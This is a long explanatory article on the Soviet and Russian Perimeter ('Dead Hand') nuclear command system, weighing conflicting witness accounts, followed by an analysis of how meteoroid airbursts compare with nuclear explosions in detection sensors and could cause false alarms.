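Perimeter was partly an answer to bad communications. Hines, a former American government analyst, interviewed retired Soviet officials for the thesis *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). It reports that Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the missile forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles after a full-scale nuclear attack. The missile forces' research institute estimated 10 per cent. Part of the trouble was the cables; only one military communications cable, for instance, connected Moscow with the Far East.

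In the early 1970s the General Staff worked to ensure that nobody could launch a nuclear weapon without authority, and by the middle of the decade it was confident that it had succeeded. General Andrian Danilevich told Hines that the next question was how to guarantee that the weapons would launch when they were supposed to. Locks that prevented unauthorized launches would also stop a loyal officer whose superiors were dead. The Soviets first added more channels, so that the same order could travel by telephone and by several radio links. They then built command rockets, missiles that carry a radio transmitter and broadcast launch orders in flight.

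A rocket is useful for this because of its height. Radio waves of short wavelength travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks them. From a height h above a planet of radius R, a transmitter can reach receivers up to a distance d along the ground, where

d = R × arccos(R ÷ (R + h))

and the angle is in radians. For a mast 100 metres high, d is about 36 kilometres. For a rocket at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres, a figure chosen only for illustration, it is about 3,400 kilometres. One rocket can therefore do the work of a long chain of masts and cables, any of which an attack might have cut.

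The United States had a similar system, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which put a radio transmitter on a Minuteman missile. Danilevich thought the Soviets had copied the idea from the Americans. In the American version, a person had to launch the missile.

Soviet engineers based their own command rocket on the SS-17, a silo-based intercontinental missile, and replaced the warheads with a radio package weighing about 1.4 tonnes. They flew it seven times between 1979 and 1986, with six successes and one partial success, and the system entered service in January 1985. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked on missile policy for the Communist Party's Central Committee, gave earlier dates. He told Hines that the command rockets were "definitely operational by the early 1980s", and the thesis elsewhere credits him with a date in the 1970s. The 1970s date is hard to believe because test flights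 began only in 1979. The early 1980s are possible, since the Soviets evidently put the system on duty before the last test.

The Soviet Union also had a weaker warning system than the United States. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), Pavel Podvig's research project, argues that the Soviets never really had dual phenomenology, the ability to confirm an attack with two independent types of sensor. They therefore had to build a command system that did not depend on leaders deciding before the first warheads arrived.

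### From activation to launch

In every detailed account of Perimeter, a person first switches it on. According to Blair, the General Staff does this by sending a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes that stop lower ranks from launching missiles on their own. The station can't order a launch until it receives this message, after which it can work without further instructions from above. Blair thought that in a real crisis the message would probably go from the General Staff's underground war room in Moscow to a radio bunker at Chekhov, about 65 kilometres to the south.

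Kataev described the same step as "unblocking" a central mechanism that otherwise prevents firing. Hines asked General Varfolomei Korobushin, the former deputy chief of staff who had been in charge of the missile forces' control systems, whether an earthquake could set off the system. Korobushin replied that the system was not switched on and that someone would activate it only during a crisis.

It isn't publicly known who may give that order. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, Russia's ordinary launch network, Kazbek, has three briefcase terminals, held in the 1990s by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Nobody has said whether all three must agree to activate Perimeter, or whether the General Staff could do it alone. It is also unclear how long an activation lasts and how the high command would cancel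 it.

Once activated, Perimeter checks for signs of nuclear explosions. Its sensors measure light from the flash, ground shaking, radiation, and overpressure, which is the sudden rise in air pressure as a blast wave passes. The system uses these measurements to assess whether nuclear weapons have hit Soviet territory.

Five former officials mentioned sensors in their accounts, but they listed different ones. Viktor Surikov, a deputy director of the main Soviet missile research institute, said that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger. His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped to build Perimeter, was the main source for the magazine article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009).

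| Account | Light | Ground shock | Radiation | Air pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Danilevich, 1992 | | Yes | | |
| Kataev, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surikov, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Yarynich, through Thompson, 2009 | | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A blank may mean only that the person giving the account didn't think to mention that sensor. Radiation and ground shock sensors each appear in four of the five accounts, so they are the safest to assume Perimeter has.

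How Perimeter combines its sensor readings matters more than which sensors it has. Korobushin spoke of a "combination" of signals, which suggests that several must appear together. Kataev's list has "or" between the items, which, read literally, means that any one would be enough. But the list comes from an English write-up of a Russian conversation, so the "or" is weak evidence.

The accounts also differ on how much damage the sensors must detect, and where. Danilevich said the ground shock had to indicate a massive strike. Blair described explosions near the radio station. Kataev said each command rocket had its own sensors. No public source gives the thresholds or the number of explosions required.

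Perimeter also checks the lines to the General Staff's war room. In Yarynich's account, described earlier, the system shuts down if the lines are open and there are no signs of attack for a time, and it moves to the next step if the lines are dead. The system checks for contact with the generals, not the president, so if an attack killed the president but the lines to the war room still worked, Perimeter would presumably leave the decision to whoever was there.

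This account doesn't cover the case where the line stays open while more explosions follow. Neither condition for the next move is then met, so perhaps the system keeps checking. Public accounts also omit how the system distinguishes a destroyed war room from a cut cable or a jammed radio, and how long a silence has to last.

Yarynich said that if explosions have occurred and communications are lost, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a deep, protected bunker, bypassing most of the normal chain of command. David Hoffman, an American journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race, describes a globe-shaped bunker with three duty officers. Daily Kos (2009), a political blog, describes three or four officers in a concrete globe outside Moscow, who may launch if a checklist confirms that the system has been activated, explosions have occurred and communications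 are lost.

Accounts differ on the size of the crew, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes only a single man with a launch button. They also differ on the location. Blair put the radio station south of Moscow, while others have placed the command post under Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. Both could be right if one is a reserve. It isn't known whether the officers must all agree, whether they can call anyone for advice, or whether they see the sensor readings themselves or only an indicator that the conditions have been met. In 2009, Yarynich told Thompson he wasn't sure whether the last control was still a button, and said it might by then have been a key or some other secure switch.

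According to Blair, the apparatus then assembles a launch order with unlock codes and sends it through a buried low-frequency antenna to command rocket sites as far as 970 kilometres away. Low-frequency radio follows the ground over long distances, and a buried antenna is more likely to survive a blast than a mast. Low frequencies carry data slowly, but a launch order can be short. The rockets record the order and then launch themselves.

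Korobushin said the command rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre (roughly 230 times normal air pressure), compared with over 100 for ordinary Soviet missile silos. Kataev said the Soviets hid the command rockets close to the missile fields but outside them, and gave them extra protection against electromagnetic pulse. Blair reported that some command rockets were on mobile SS-25 launchers. Their number and current locations are secret.

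In Kataev's description, once the high command has unblocked the system, sensors at each command rocket can fire it directly, without a final order from a central bunker. If that is how Perimeter works, the crew with the checklist has no part in it. Kataev also described another way to launch the same rockets, in which the leaders order retaliation but have too little time for the normal procedure. Command rockets are therefore useful even without an automatic trigger, so their existence doesn't prove that there is one.

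Each rocket broadcasts a coded order to fire as it flies. Blair says the rockets cross all the missile fields, while Kataev says each rocket was linked to a particular cluster of missiles. Either way, the missiles that receive the order launch without any action by local crews. Blair says this includes truck-mounted missiles. Kataev's scenario assumed that the missiles had by then been retargeted from enemy missiles to economic targets, since there is little point in destroying a silo that is already empty. Hines's interviewees mostly spoke about land-based missiles, but none of them ruled out a role for submarines. Outsiders don't know whether a launch crew could block the signal if it disagreed.

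Blair puts a command rocket's flight at 30 minutes. Suppose American land-based missiles launch at minute 0 and start to land at minute 30. Even if Perimeter and its crew took no time at all, the command rocket would broadcast from about minute 30 to minute 60. The missiles that received its order would need about another half hour to reach the United States, so their warheads would land between roughly minute 60 and minute 90. Korobushin said that with working communications an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds, but the designers built the slower rocket because they expected to lose that network.

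### The test of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. In 1993, Blair described the launches as a rehearsal of Perimeter's whole launch chain, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. American officials corroborated key details of his account.

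The exercise began when the General Staff activated the system and sent the "fail deadly" message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the radio station in the Moscow military district. The station then sent a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket was an SS-20, a mobile missile with a shorter range than those Blair said would serve as command rockets in wartime. It flew to within radio range of SS-18s, very large intercontinental missiles based in Kazakhstan, and relayed the order from space. One SS-18 then launched from its silo towards an impact area on the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast.

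The 40 minutes are a little puzzling. If the relay rocket flew for about half an hour, it had already come down when the SS-18 took off, so the SS-18 apparently launched at least ten minutes after receiving its order. Blair gives no reason for the delay. The testers may have built it in, or the SS-18 may have needed preparation that a missile on alert would not. The relay rocket might also have flown longer in the test, but an SS-20's shorter range makes that unlikely.

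The test is the best physical evidence about Perimeter, because American sensors tracked the two missiles independently of Russian accounts. It is mainly evidence that the rocket and the relay worked. There was no nuclear explosion for Perimeter's own sensors to detect, and nobody had destroyed the General Staff, so the testers must have simulated those conditions or skipped them. American intelligence also couldn't have seen from space whether an officer at the radio station turned a key before the order went out, which is the point on which the witnesses disagree.

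### Whether anyone has to decide

In Blair's 1993 account, a small team had to be present at the radio station "to carry out certain mechanical procedures", and the rest was "totally automated". Yarynich described a crew that chooses. The difference is one extra condition:

Blair: launch if the system is active AND it detects nuclear explosions AND the General Staff is silent.

Yarynich: launch if all of that is true AND the crew decides to fire.

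The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Blair doesn't say whether the team he describes had to do anything by hand after the sensors had registered an attack. Its members could have stopped a launch only if there was still a step they could refuse to carry out at that point. By 2007 he was describing the system as "semi-automatic".

Loose wording has added to the confusion. Thompson writes that Perimeter's purpose was to guarantee "an automatic Soviet response", but his own article describes people in a bunker with the power to decide. When he asked Yarynich what he would do if he were alone in the bunker with the checklist complete, Yarynich said, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

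The Soviets may have built a version with no crew. Four of the officials whom Hines interviewed discussed such a trigger, and they split evenly on whether it was built.

| Witness | Former position | What he said about the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | In charge of control systems for the missile forces | It was in place in 1992, and nobody needed to push a button |
| Kataev | Central Committee adviser on the defence industry | It was one of two ways to fire the command rockets, and they were operational by the early 1980s |
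| Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | The Soviets had the idea but rejected it because it could cause an accidental war |
| Surikov | Deputy director of the main missile research institute | He designed it, but Marshal Akhromeev turned it down |

The two men who said the trigger existed were not independent witnesses. Korobushin's interview took place in Kataev's office, and Kataev joined in. Hines and colleagues say they tried to question people alone so that they wouldn't influence one another, but couldn't always do so. Korobushin was also answering a question about an American directive on nuclear strategy, which people had interpreted as calling for early strikes on the Soviet leadership. He replied that such strikes would have been futile. A Soviet general had an obvious reason to want an American to believe that, and Hines remembers Korobushin speaking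 with some anger.

Surikov's account goes against his own interest, since an engineer gains little by saying that his design was rejected. But he said that Akhromeev rejected the trigger on the advice of Korobushin, who had told Hines that it was in operation. Unless Surikov and Korobushin were talking about different versions, one of them was wrong.

Danilevich's interview is the only one of the four known to have been taped, which Hines and colleagues considered the best kind of record, but his account is still not entirely clear. He says that after a massive strike a missile went up and gave the signal for the automatic use of the remaining weapons, which sounds like a working dead hand. A few minutes later he says that the idea "was rejected and it was not developed in practice". A phrase between the two statements is marked as unclear. He may have meant that the rocket worked automatically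 once somebody had launched it, and that only the automatic trigger was rejected.

Another general, Iurii Kirshin, told Hines that Danilevich was among the best-informed men in the Soviet forces on strategy, and that Korobushin knew the technology but might not have known the context of his orders. Kirshin's assessment is useful, but less so than it seems, because Hines had asked him about first strikes and limited nuclear war. Korobushin's old job should have made him the better witness on control hardware.

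Hines concluded that the Soviets very probably deployed the command rockets, and that they designed an automatic trigger and possibly built a prototype. He found it unclear whether they ever fully deployed and activated the trigger. However, the National Security Archive notes that Steven Zaloga, a historian of Soviet weapons, and Blair held that Perimeter entered service with an automatic trigger.

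Most likely, Soviet engineers designed a trigger that needed no people, senior officers decided against it, and the system went into service with a crew. Hoffman and the account in Daily Kos both say more or less this, and Podvig also holds that a launch requires human action. This version agrees with Surikov and Danilevich and doesn't conflict with Blair's description of a small team. In some accounts, "Dead Hand" refers only to the abandoned automatic version and "Perimeter" to the crewed one, which would explain why two honest men could disagree about whether the Dead Hand was ever built.

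Hines infers that Akhromeev rejected the trigger after he became chief of the General Staff on 6 September 1984. The system was tested ten weeks later and entered service in January 1985. Four months is too short to redesign a nuclear command system, so the crewed version must already have existed, or Akhromeev made his decision earlier, in a previous post.

That account could still be wrong, because the evidence gets weaker the closer it comes to the crew. Tracked flights and several witnesses support the existence of the command rockets. No physical evidence supports the claim that the system stays off until a crisis, but people who disagree about almost everything else agree on it. The only evidence for the sensors is what people remember. The evidence that the crew is free to refuse comes mainly from Yarynich, Hoffman and the people they spoke to.

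Dozens of articles repeat the four conditions, but the evidence for them all comes from what one retired colonel, Yarynich, told one journalist, Thompson. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* relies on Thompson's article, as does the summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which calls the system "alleged". Yarynich had worked on Perimeter, so he is a good witness, but he also admired it, telling Thompson that "the Perimeter system is very, very nice."

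### What Russians have said about it since

Blair wrote in 1993 that the Russians were spending lavishly to modernise Perimeter and kept it on combat alert at all times. Less than a year earlier, Korobushin had said that the system was not on. Both statements could be true, because crews can be at their posts with the equipment ready while the General Staff withholds the message that activates it.

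Yarynich said in 2009 that the system was continuously being upgraded. Thompson said in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that it was "still in place" but on a lower alert than before. Thompson had also described the system to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, who replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Woolsey's reaction would be odd if American intelligence had long understood the system, though he may have had reasons to sound surprised.

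The clearest official statement came in 2011, when Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in an interview with the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter was operational. He was in a position to know, but he also had reason to say the system worked even if it didn't, because it can deter an attack only if adversaries believe in it. His confirmation makes it very likely that something called Perimeter was in service in 2011, but it doesn't show whether the system still used its 1980s equipment or who had the final say over a launch.

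In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the missile forces, warned that Perimeter might become ineffective after the United States left the treaty that banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Presumably he worried that such missiles, based close to Russia, could destroy much of its arsenal before the system could order a launch. A retired officer who wants more money for missiles might exaggerate this problem, but the warning is still more informative than a boast because a command rocket can only give orders to missiles that have survived.

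In December 2014 Russia opened a new national command centre, which took over work that the General Staff's old headquarters had done for fifty years, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. If Perimeter still checks for a link to the General Staff, someone may have had to decide whether a link to the new centre counts, though nobody has said so publicly.

In November 2020 Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today". The Moscow Times (2020) included a paragraph about Perimeter in its report of the meeting, but the connection was the newspaper's own. The remark is evidence that Russia wanted to spend money on nuclear command, but it hardly counts as news about Perimeter.

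Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, mentioned the "Dead Hand" while arguing online with Donald Trump in the summer of 2025. Trump responded to the threat on 1 August by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move, although Medvedev had given no information about Perimeter's condition. As of October 2026, Russia had released no design, test record or photograph that would let an outsider check whether the system works, or whether a crew still has to act on the sensor readings before the rockets launch.

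## How a meteoroid explosion appears to nuclear-detection sensors

Perimeter's sensors reportedly respond to light, ground shaking, radiation and air pressure. A meteoroid that explodes in the atmosphere produces a flash and a pressure wave and may shake the ground a little, but it gives off no nuclear radiation. The explosion could therefore resemble a bomb in the light, pressure and perhaps seismic readings, but not in the radiation readings.

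### From a falling rock to an explosion

Meteoroids hit the atmosphere at speeds between 11.2 and about 70 kilometres a second, according to *Simulated LSST Observations of Real Metre-scale Imminent Impactors* (2026). They contain nothing explosive. All of the energy comes from their motion, and it equals half the mass times the square of the speed:

E = ½mv²

Take a round body 10 metres across with a density of 1,500 kilograms per cubic metre, the figure that Chow and Brown (2025), in *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, use for objects of about this size. Its mass is about 785,000 kilograms. At 20 kilometres a second, its energy is

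E = ½ × 785,000 × (20,000)² ≈ 1.57 × 10¹⁴ joules

A kiloton of TNT is 4.184 × 10¹² joules, so this body carries about 38 kilotons, or two and a half times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the same rock would carry about 12 kilotons at the slowest entry speed and about 460 at the fastest.

A meteoroid explodes because the air in front of it can't move aside fast enough, and the resulting pressure breaks it apart. That pressure is roughly the density of the air times the square of the meteoroid's speed. The meteoroid that burst near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, in February 2013 was moving at 18.6 kilometres a second. At that speed, the pressure reaches about 0.7 megapascals, seven times air pressure at sea level, at a height of 45 kilometres. Chow and Brown give roughly the same figure for the strength of the meteoroid, which was mostly weakly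 cemented material with a few solid rocks inside.

Once a meteoroid starts to break up, its pieces spread out and meet more air, which slows them and breaks them further. The air also gets denser as they fall. Most of the energy therefore goes into the atmosphere within a second or two, as heat, light and a shock wave, in what is called an airburst.

The Chelyabinsk airburst released about 440 kilotons and was brightest at a height of 23.3 kilometres. Chow and Brown list 14 large airbursts between 1994 and 2024, all of which were brightest between 19 and 36 kilometres up. A bomb meant to flatten a city explodes within a couple of kilometres of the ground, and one meant for a command bunker explodes on the ground or close to it. This height difference explains much of why the signals reaching sensors on the surface differ.

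### Which signals overlap

| Signal | Nuclear explosion on or near the ground | Meteoroid airburst |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | Two peaks, usually within a fraction of a second | One or more uneven peaks, often over a second or longer, from a moving source |
| Blast wave | Destroys buildings nearby | Usually weak at the ground, though the largest bursts break windows |
| Infrasound | Travels thousands of kilometres | Travels thousands of kilometres |
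| Ground shock | Strong nearby | Weak, and mostly caused by the air wave pressing on the ground |
| Nuclear radiation | Gamma rays and neutrons at once, radioactive debris afterwards | None |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Strong near the explosion | Weak radio signals at most |

A nuclear explosion produces a double flash through a process that a meteoroid doesn't reproduce. X-rays from the bomb heat the surrounding air until it glows, which makes the first peak. A shock wave then spreads outwards, and the light dims because the air in the shock wave is so hot that it becomes opaque and hides the even hotter air inside. As the shock wave expands and cools, it turns transparent again, and the interior shines through to make the second peak. For a bomb the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima, the light is dimmest about a hundredth of a second after detonation, and the second peak comes about a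 tenth of a second later.

A meteoroid brightens as it falls into thicker air, and it flares whenever a large piece breaks off. The U.S. Air Force's *July 7 Bolide* (1995), a press notice about a daylight fireball over the eastern United States, reports a main flash lasting about 1.2 seconds. A meteoroid can flare twice, so counting peaks isn't enough to distinguish it from the normal double flash of a bomb. Timing is a much better test, because a bomb's first peak is over in thousandths of a second, too fast for a meteoroid to match. But a single flash doesn't rule out a bomb, because one exploded very high up, where the air is thin, doesn't produce the normal double flash.

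Movement can also help distinguish a fireball from a bomb, whose flash stays where the bomb went off. SpaceNews published satellite data on the 23 July 2001 fireball over the eastern United States. Infrared sensors tracked it from a height of 82 kilometres down to 32 as it travelled about 140 kilometres west. The University of Western Ontario's *Fireball Detection* describes a similar track over Siberia in September 2002, from 62 kilometres down to 30. Detecting this movement requires an instrument that records position as well as brightness. A simple light sensor on the ground might record only that the sky had become very bright.

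The blast wave is where height matters most. As a rule of thumb, the pressure at distance d from an explosion of E kilotons is about the same as the pressure at distance

d ÷ ∛E

from an explosion of one kiloton. Directly below the Chelyabinsk burst, the blast was therefore about as strong as it would be three kilometres from a one-kiloton explosion. This was still enough to break thousands of windows, and Chow and Brown put the number of injured at 1,600. For a 10-kiloton airburst at 30 kilometres, the equivalent distance is 14 kilometres. Weak blast waves fade roughly in proportion to distance, so the pressure would be between a fifth and a quarter of that at Chelyabinsk. For a 10-kiloton bomb two kilometres away, the equivalent distance is less than one kilometre. (The rule ignores the thin air at height and the long path along which a meteoroid sheds its energy, so these are only rough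 comparisons.)

A pressure sensor with a high threshold would therefore miss nearly every airburst. The delay between flash and blast can also help distinguish a meteoroid from a nearby bomb. Sound takes more than a minute to travel 23 kilometres, whereas the blast from a bomb two kilometres away arrives within about six seconds. But a distant bomb could also produce a long delay, so the delay helps only if other evidence shows how far away the explosion was.

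Infrasound is sound too low for people to hear, and it loses little energy as it travels. It separates the two kinds of explosion badly. Silber, ReVelle and colleagues (2009), in *An estimate of the terrestrial influx of large meteoroids from infrasonic measurements*, worked with old records from a US Air Force network built to detect large nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. To estimate the energy of a meteoroid, they could use a formula that the Air Force had derived from bombs:

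log(E ÷ 2) = 3.34 × log(P) − 2.58

Here E is the energy in kilotons and P is the period in seconds of the strongest wave. The formula divides E by two on the assumption that a bomb loses half of its energy as radiation. A period of 15 seconds gives about 45 kilotons. The same formula can be used for meteoroids and bombs, which shows how similar the two can sound from far away.

The network recorded ten fireballs between 1960 and 1972. Other evidence, such as seismic or radio records, confirmed nine of them. The largest, off South Africa in August 1963, was identified as a meteoroid from infrasound alone. An earlier analysis estimated its energy at about 1,100 kilotons.

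Those seismic records show that an airburst can shake the ground, but an explosion high in the air passes very little of its energy into the earth, far less than a bomb exploding on the surface. The two would be confused on a seismometer only if its threshold were low or the bomb were far away.

Nuclear radiation is the clearest way to tell the two apart, because a meteoroid produces no gamma rays, neutrons or fresh fission products, and detecting any of them indicates a nuclear explosion. Their absence is less conclusive, because air absorbs the gamma rays and neutrons within a few kilometres and debris may take hours or days to reach a detector. A radiation sensor close to a nuclear ground burst would identify it immediately, but one 50 kilometres away might register nothing from either kind of explosion.

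A bomb produces an electromagnetic pulse when its gamma rays knock electrons out of the air. Meteoroids can produce faint radio signals, but none strong enough to burn out equipment. Barrett points out that an explosion's small size alone wouldn't reassure an officer who feared a pulse attack, because some analysts believe that weapons designed for this purpose have yields of only about a kiloton. But such a weapon would damage electronics over a wide area, so if radios and power lines keep working normally, the flash was probably something else.

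### How often airbursts happen

Small airbursts are common and large ones are rare, but estimates of how often they occur have changed a good deal. Barrett uses the estimate in *Detection of Meteoroid Impacts by Optical Sensors in Earth Orbit* (Tagliaferri, Spalding and colleagues, 1994) that about eight airbursts a year release at least one kiloton, and that about one of those reaches 20 kilotons.

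Peter Brown and colleagues published lower rates in *Nature* in 2002, using more than 300 flashes that American military satellites had recorded over about eight years. *Study reduces risks of asteroid impact* (Foust, 2002) reports that the largest burst in an average year releases about five kilotons of energy, while a 25-kiloton burst occurs every four years and a one-megaton burst about once a century. If bursts of other energies follow the same curve, there are about four a year of at least one kiloton, and one of at least 20 kilotons every three or four years.

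| Estimate | At least 1 kiloton | At least 20 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Tagliaferri and colleagues, 1994 | 8 a year | 1 a year |
| Brown and colleagues, 2002 | About 4 a year | 1 every 3 to 4 years |
| Silber and colleagues, 2009 | 4.5 a year | 1 every 16 months |
| Chow and Brown, 2025 | | 5 in 30 years |

Part of the gap between the 1994 and 2002 rates may come from how analysts converted light into energy. A satellite measures only the flash, so analysts have to estimate what share of the total energy it represents. SpaceNews (2002) describes how Brown's team calibrated this step by comparing satellite, camera and infrasound records of more than a dozen large meteors. If the older energies were too high by a factor of two to four, correcting them would bring the older rates down to the 2002 curve. Coverage may also matter, since an estimate from incomplete records must allow for unrecorded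 bursts. Chance plays a part too, especially at 20 kilotons, where a few more or fewer events change the estimated rate. The 2002 rates deserve more weight because they use calibrated energies.

Silber and colleagues estimated a much higher rate for large bursts. In their formula, 4.5 × E^(−0.6) bursts of at least E kilotons occur each year. They had data on only ten fireballs, and they warn that a few events determine the curve at high energies.

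The newest data support the lower figures. Five of the 14 airbursts in Chow and Brown's table reached 20 kilotons, an average of one every six years. The table omits the Mediterranean burst of June 2002, which Foust reports at 25 kilotons. Including it raises the average to one every five years. Other bursts may be missing too, because the table includes only objects wider than about 7.5 metres, and a smaller object could exceed 20 kilotons if it moved fast enough.

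Telescope observations suggest that objects about 10 metres across hit Earth once every 20 to 40 years, but fireball records suggest once every two or three. *NEOMOD 2* (2023), a model of near-Earth asteroids, narrows this gap a little by finding that small asteroids are more likely to hit than large ones. Chow and Brown found no evidence that the extra impacts came from the recent breakup of a larger asteroid. Nobody has yet explained the rest of the gap. The fireball records are the better guide to the risk of false alarms because they count the explosions themselves.

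Bursts like Chelyabinsk are much rarer. *The frequency of window damage caused by bolide airbursts* (2018) estimates that an object 20 metres across, about the size of the Chelyabinsk meteoroid, enters the atmosphere every 50 to 100 years. Most airbursts happen over the ocean or empty land.

### The Vela flash and the Pacific burst

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, one of a series built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash near the Prince Edward Islands, between South Africa and Antarctica. A White House panel of scientists concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion. One possible explanation, they said, was that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite itself and knocked loose debris, which then glinted in the sunlight close to the sensors. The satellite's two light sensors had given different readings of the flash's relative brightness, which fits a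 source a few metres away better than one on Earth.

Many other analysts rejected this explanation. Researchers found underwater sound signals that seemed to match an explosion, and the most widely held view today is that Israel tested a weapon, perhaps with South African help. The American government has never publicly settled the question.

The meteoroid proposed in the Vela case was a speck that never reached the atmosphere, so the case is not an example of an airburst that looked like a bomb, though people sometimes mention the two together. If the critics are right, officials made the opposite mistake and blamed a meteoroid for a real nuclear explosion. A government that wants to avoid a diplomatic crisis has a reason to prefer the natural explanation, while a frightened government may be more inclined to believe it was a bomb.

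According to Barrett, American satellites first detected an October 1990 burst over the central Pacific as a possible nuclear event. The burst released more than a kiloton of energy, and the Defense Department took several months to establish that an asteroid had caused it.

Those months show that the flash was hard to classify with the methods of the time, but not that anyone wondered whether a war had begun. A single explosion over open ocean, with no missile in flight and nothing destroyed, looks more like a secret test than an attack, and there is no public record of any forces going on alert. The same flash over a capital city would have caused more alarm.

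### What General Worden told Congress

On 6 June 2002 a meteoroid exploded over the Mediterranean between Crete and Libya. India and Pakistan had mobilised against each other after an attack on the Indian parliament the previous December, and many governments feared a nuclear war.

In a July speech, *Military Perspectives on the Near-Earth Object (NEO) Threat* (Worden, 2002), Brigadier General Simon Worden, a senior officer at US Space Command and later at Strategic Command, asked his audience to imagine the same flash and shock wave over Delhi or Islamabad. He repeated the warning to a House subcommittee on 3 October. Neither India nor Pakistan, he said, had sensors that could distinguish an asteroid from a nuclear explosion, and the "resulting panic" could have set off a nuclear war.

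The burst was real and large. Worden compared it to the Hiroshima bomb, while Foust gives about 25 kilotons. Worden knew the satellite data well, as he had helped write the 1994 and 2002 estimates of airburst rates. His point about timing also roughly holds. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so if the object had arrived about three and a half hours earlier at the same latitude, it would have burst near Islamabad, about 600 kilometres north of Delhi.

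Worden offered much less support for his claim that India and Pakistan had no suitable sensors. He stated this as fact in the July speech. In his October testimony, *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (Worden, 2002), he added "to our knowledge" and said he was speaking as a scientist and not for the Defense Department. He described no Indian or Pakistani instrument and no procedure for handling an unexplained explosion. He may have known more from classified sources, though nothing he said in public indicates this.

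Press reports made the claim broader. CBS News' *A Different Kind Of Asteroid Risk* reports Worden as saying that American instruments can tell a natural explosion from a man-made one within a minute, and that no other nuclear state could do so. Neither statement is in his written testimony, though he may have made them aloud. The claim about other states is hard to believe of Russia, which had its own warning satellites and decades of practice in monitoring foreign nuclear tests. CBS News also reports that asteroids explode "with the violence of a nuclear bomb" at least 30 times a year. Worden had said that satellites detect about 30 bursts a year and that the one he described was among the largest. Most are far less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

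The claim that the flash could have led to war is the weakest part of the argument. A 25-kiloton burst at a height of 30 kilometres would produce about a third of the pressure felt under the Chelyabinsk burst. Worden himself thought that a ship directly below would "possibly" have suffered minor damage. People in Islamabad would have been frightened, but anyone with a working telephone could have confirmed within minutes that the city was still standing. The danger would have been greatest in those first minutes, or if commanders had mistaken the flash for a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse attack, which would have left buildings intact.

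Worden was also arguing for a Natural Impact Warning Clearinghouse, with fewer than ten extra staff at existing warning centres, and a larger military role in tracking asteroids. David Morrison, a NASA astronomer whose reply appears with the July speech, shared his worry about misidentification and supported faster release of the data. But Morrison suspected that two other large impacts Worden cited, over the Amazon in the 1930s and central Asia in the 1940s, had never happened. Worden also told Congress of a 100-kiloton burst over Greenland in 1996. Chow and Brown list no such event, but they also omit the Mediterranean burst.

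The Chelyabinsk explosion was in some ways a natural test of Worden's scenario. It released nearly thirty times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb over a nuclear-armed country, without warning, and injured people. There is no public sign that Russia's nuclear forces took it for an attack. But Russia and the United States were not in a crisis in February 2013, and Perimeter was presumably switched off. Russia also had far more experience with nuclear warning than India or Pakistan had in 2002, and within minutes residents were sharing videos of a fireball crossing the sky. The case shows that a large airburst doesn't automatically cause a nuclear alarm, but not what would happen during a war scare.

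It isn't publicly known whether India or Pakistan could make the distinction today, so Worden's claim about their sensors remains unproven but has not been refuted. Both countries have more satellites and better communications than in 2002, but neither has published evidence of what its sensors can do. Neither has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose organisation sends data from its worldwide monitoring network to the states that have signed.

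### How quickly anyone can identify a burst

The owner of a suitable satellite can identify a burst fastest, because light reaches the sensor almost at once and the shape of the flash is available as soon as the flash ends. The U.S. Air Force's *Detection of Bolide* (2001) reports that analysts examined the "optical waveform" of the July 2001 fireball and "determined [it] to be non-nuclear", but it doesn't say how long they took. If the one-minute figure in CBS News is right, the United States could recognise a natural burst well within the flight time of a missile, far faster than the months needed in 1990. The two figures may not measure the same thing, however, since a quick judgement that a flash is probably natural takes less evidence than a formal finding about its cause.

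Other countries have to wait until Washington releases the data, and the delay has varied widely:

| Fireball | Time before public information |
|---|---|
| July 1995, eastern United States | 32 days |
| July 2001, eastern United States | 4 days |
| December 2018, Bering Sea | More than 3 months |
| June 2019, Caribbean | 3 days or less |

Eos' *Fireball over the Bering Sea* attributes the slow Bering Sea report partly to the holidays and a government shutdown. The Caribbean report came faster because it didn't depend on the military. *Nuke Sensors Detect Asteroid Explosion* (2019) reports that a test-ban monitoring station in Bermuda recorded the sound, which indicated an energy of three to five kilotons, and that an American weather satellite photographed the flash.

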